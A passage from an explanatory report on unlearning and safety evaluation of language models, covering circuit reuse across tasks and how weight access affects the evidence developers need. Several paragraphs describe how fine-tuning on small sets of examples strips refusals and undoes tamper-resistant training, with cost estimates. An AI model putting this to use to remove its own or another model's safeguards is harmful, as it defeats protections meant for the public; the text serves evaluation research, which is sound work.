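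Filtering also depends on finding the unwanted text in a very large dataset. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that directs unwanted knowledge into chosen weights during training, so developers can remove those weights later.

### Why a surviving head is not a surviving capability

Researchers can also overestimate what a model has kept. They might find that the heads from an old circuit still work and conclude that the capability is only hidden, even though those heads also serve other tasks.

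*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that most of the attention heads in GPT-2 medium that copy the right name in the IOI task also copy the right colour in a task about coloured objects. If fine-tuning destroyed the model's ability to identify the repeated name, the copying heads could survive because they remain useful for colours. Their survival would make the IOI task easier to relearn, but it wouldn't mean the model still had the complete mechanism.

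Different tasks often share circuit components in larger models too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in Llama 3.2 3B and found 17 components common to all six, 14 of them MLP layers. A layer can contain many separate features, so two tasks may use the same layer without performing the same computation. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to each task.

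*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) likewise found that searches on different tasks returned different sets of heads, but that these sets repeatedly included a shared core. *CASS* (2026) reports little overlap between the most selective heads for many pairs of tasks, which seems to conflict with this finding. However, it defines selectivity by how much more a head contributes to one task than it does on average, which favours specialised heads and tends to leave out general-purpose ones.

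*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that a head shared between tasks may respond to different facts in each, and that its output may affect later components differently. Testing a head on an easier task therefore does not establish that it still works in the task the model has lost.

If an attention head does the same thing in the unlearned model and in a retain model, which never had the capability, the head's survival is no evidence that the capability remains. Researchers should look for parts of the mechanism that the retain model lacks, and test whether those parts still work together on the lost task.

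### Who can retrain the model

The evidence a developer needs depends on who can change the weights. If a company keeps a model on its own servers and does not allow fine-tuning, it can reasonably focus on testing behaviour, including under prompts meant to get around safeguards. If customers can fine-tune the model, the company also needs to test how easily fine-tuning removes refusals, since training on a hundred harmless examples can remove them.

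The US agency NTIA's *Public Safety* report notes that providers of closed models can guard against misuse of their fine-tuning services. Developers who publish a model's weights have much less control and cannot take the weights back. Showing that an open model is safe in normal use therefore gives little assurance that it will stay safe if someone retrains it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that a few dozen training examples can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning within minutes.

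An attack's success depends on the attacker's resources as well as their access. Maiwald and colleagues' estimate of $50 assumes that a suitable dataset already exists, and finding or producing one may be the hardest part. Testers should therefore report the data and expertise that a successful attack needed, along with its computing cost.

In March 2026, CDO Magazine's *NIST Seeks Industry Partners to Host Open-Weight AI Models* reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was looking for companies to host and run open-weight models for national security evaluations. Evaluators can test a model's behaviour by running it, but they also need to retrain it to find out how easily someone could restore a dangerous capability.
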